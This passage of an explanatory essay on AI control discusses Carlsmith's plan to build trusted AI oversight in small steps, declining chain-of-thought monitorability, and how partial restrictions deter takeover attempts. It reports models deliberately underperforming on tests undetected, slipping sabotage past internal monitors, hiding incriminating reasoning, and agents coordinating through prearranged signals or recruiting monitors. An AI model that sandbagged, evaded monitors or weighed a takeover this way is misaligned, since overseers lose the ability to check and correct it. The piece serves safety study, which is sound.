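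Developers might catch an attacker that deliberately underperforms by predicting how well a model with its training should perform and investigating if it does much worse. Even an attacker that tries its best may miss something. As Carlsmith notes, a prison that holds one clever inmate might not hold an equally clever one who thinks of a different way out. A copy of the system may also differ from the original in a way that only a superintelligent agent would know how to exploit.

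He concludes that people should be very sceptical of any plan that depends on firmly restricting a superintelligent agent without trusted superhuman help.

### Building up trusted help in small steps

The regress ends if people can trust one of the helpers, and Carlsmith hopes to reach that point gradually. People and weak trusted AIs would check a slightly stronger model. Once they had good reason to trust it, that model would help them check the next, and so on until they had superhuman help they could trust.

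The weaker AIs at each step would have some advantages. People could run many copies of them, let them spend a long time on each check, and give them control over the stronger model's surroundings. They would only have to recognise a plot, and the stronger model couldn't practise on them, because a failed attempt might expose it. If the steps are small enough, these advantages might make up for the difference in ability.

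The process might fail at the first step, though. Weak models are trustworthy because they can't scheme effectively, but the strongest model that is too weak to scheme may also be too weak to check the next one. If so, people would have to check it themselves, which would be slow and expensive.

Errors can also add up. If it takes ten steps to reach superhuman help, and people have a 95 per cent chance of being right each time they accept a model as trusted, the chance that they are right all ten times is about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent. A mistake may be hard to correct later, because a disloyal model that people trust would help to decide whether they trust its successor. Fewer, larger steps would leave fewer chances for error, but each judgement would be harder.

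The reason for trusting AIs also has to change as they become more capable. People can trust GPT-4 because of what it can't do, but to trust a model that is able to scheme, they need to know enough about its motives. Carlsmith therefore thinks people will probably need real success at shaping AIs' motives well before they build superintelligent agents. He recommends relying heavily on restrictions only for a while, and using the restricted AIs' work to develop a mature science of motives. So this way out of the regress requires more than preventing AIs from coordinating.

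*AI for AI safety* quotes critics who say that such plans get the order wrong, because people have to solve alignment before they can use AIs safely and effectively. The objection seems too strong for models that cannot yet scheme, which can already do useful work such as searching records for misbehaviour. It is more convincing for later steps, where the AIs doing the alignment research would benefit if the research failed.

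Developers may not take small steps. The size of the jump from one model to the next depends on how much computing power a company has and what its rivals are doing, as well as on what its current models can check. AIs that help develop the next model could also shorten the time between steps. If AIs learn to speed up development before they learn to do good safety research, people will have less time for each judgement as those judgements get harder. A company that wants small steps must therefore be willing to delay a model it could already train.

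### How much of AI reasoning people can still read

Weaker AIs can check a stronger one more easily if they can read its reasoning. Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

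OpenAI gives some reasons not to be too alarmed. It hasn't seen evidence that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary text, so the model may mainly be able to evade monitors on tasks that need little reasoning. The findings also come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

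These points are only partly reassuring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that monitorability was "significantly lower" for most lengths of output, even for monitors with full context. Fewer flags are also weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts. On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also warned that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what can be concluded from the results.

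An agent that can control its written reasoning could plan with other agents while keeping that reasoning harmless in appearance to its overseers. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on a measure of this control, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that a model may have this control without using it, though it probably needs it to mislead monitors deliberately.

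Astra is also substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a written chain of thought, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Press reports attribute this to a "looped" design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't see any of the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

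The trend differs between companies. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but still legible and, after adjusting for length, no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better at controlling its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview. But its internal tests suggest that the written reasoning of its more powerful models is becoming more faithful to how they reach their answers.

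Comparing these results is difficult because the companies use different tests. Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring works only if five conditions hold:

- The model needs to write out its reasoning for complex tasks.
- People can read what it writes.
- The text reflects how the model actually reached its answer.
- The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
- Reading the reasoning catches more than watching actions alone.

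They propose a measure for each of the five conditions and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of these measures but not all. Agents that coordinate could break the fourth condition without hiding anything, by recruiting the monitor. The second condition is also getting harder to meet. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled to follow the original.

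The third condition can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave small open models difficult medical cases. They looked at correct diagnoses that a model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving without reasoning first, and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis when one fact about the patient was missing. If a model is right 50 per cent of the time with a fact and 40 per cent without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the diagnoses and a clinical detail at least 24 per cent. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

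Bürger and colleagues expect a model's reasoning to reveal more when the behaviour people are looking for requires many consecutive reasoning steps. If this holds for stronger models, a coding agent that works out a new takeover plan would probably have to write much of it down. But an AI reviewer that changes its decision because of a prearranged signal might never mention the signal. Reading the agents' reasoning would therefore be much better at catching new plans than at stopping agents from starting a plan they already share.

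Even this may not last long. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, this kind of monitoring very probably won't be able to do the job it does now. That is a guess, but OpenAI itself says its results underscore the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

Developers could slow the decline by not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, since such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. Publishing the measures would also make a decline easier to notice, although Davies and Bearman acknowledge that OpenAI reported the problem in Astra and released it anyway. They want outside evaluators working inside the companies to repeat their comparison with deeper access, which could warn people earlier that their agents are becoming impossible to follow.

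### What partial restrictions can still achieve

Restrictions may still help even if a superintelligent agent has some chance of beating them. Carlsmith argues that lowering the chance of success makes a takeover attempt less worthwhile for the agent, even if it could still try. Suppose again that an agent gains 10 from a successful takeover and loses 20 from a failed one. With a 90 per cent chance of success, trying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7. If restrictions cut that chance to 60 per cent, trying is worth −2, and the agent does better by behaving.

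Restrictions can also work together with rewards when neither would be enough alone. A credible offer worth 5 wins over only an agent that is less than 83 per cent sure of success. It would fail with an agent that is 90 per cent sure, but would work if restrictions cut that confidence to 80 per cent.

Slightly reducing a very dominant agent's chance of success does little to deter it. If restrictions cut that chance from 99 to 95 per cent, trying still has an expected value of 8.5. An agent that wants power much more than it fears failure will also accept worse odds. Keeping agents apart could have a larger effect than most restrictions, because a plot might then need ten willing agents instead of one. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters even after people have left the sweet spot and depend on AIs choosing not to take over. In his view, people are more vulnerable when a takeover would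 require fewer AIs and less coordination.

Whether an agent is deterred depends on its own estimate of its chances, which may differ from its overseers' estimate. If the company closes nine channels and a superintelligent agent knows of a tenth, the engineers may believe they have made a plot nearly hopeless while the agent's expected gain has hardly changed. An agent that finds its chances poor may also wait for better ones. The company would then have gained some time, but it couldn't tell from the agent's good behaviour how much.
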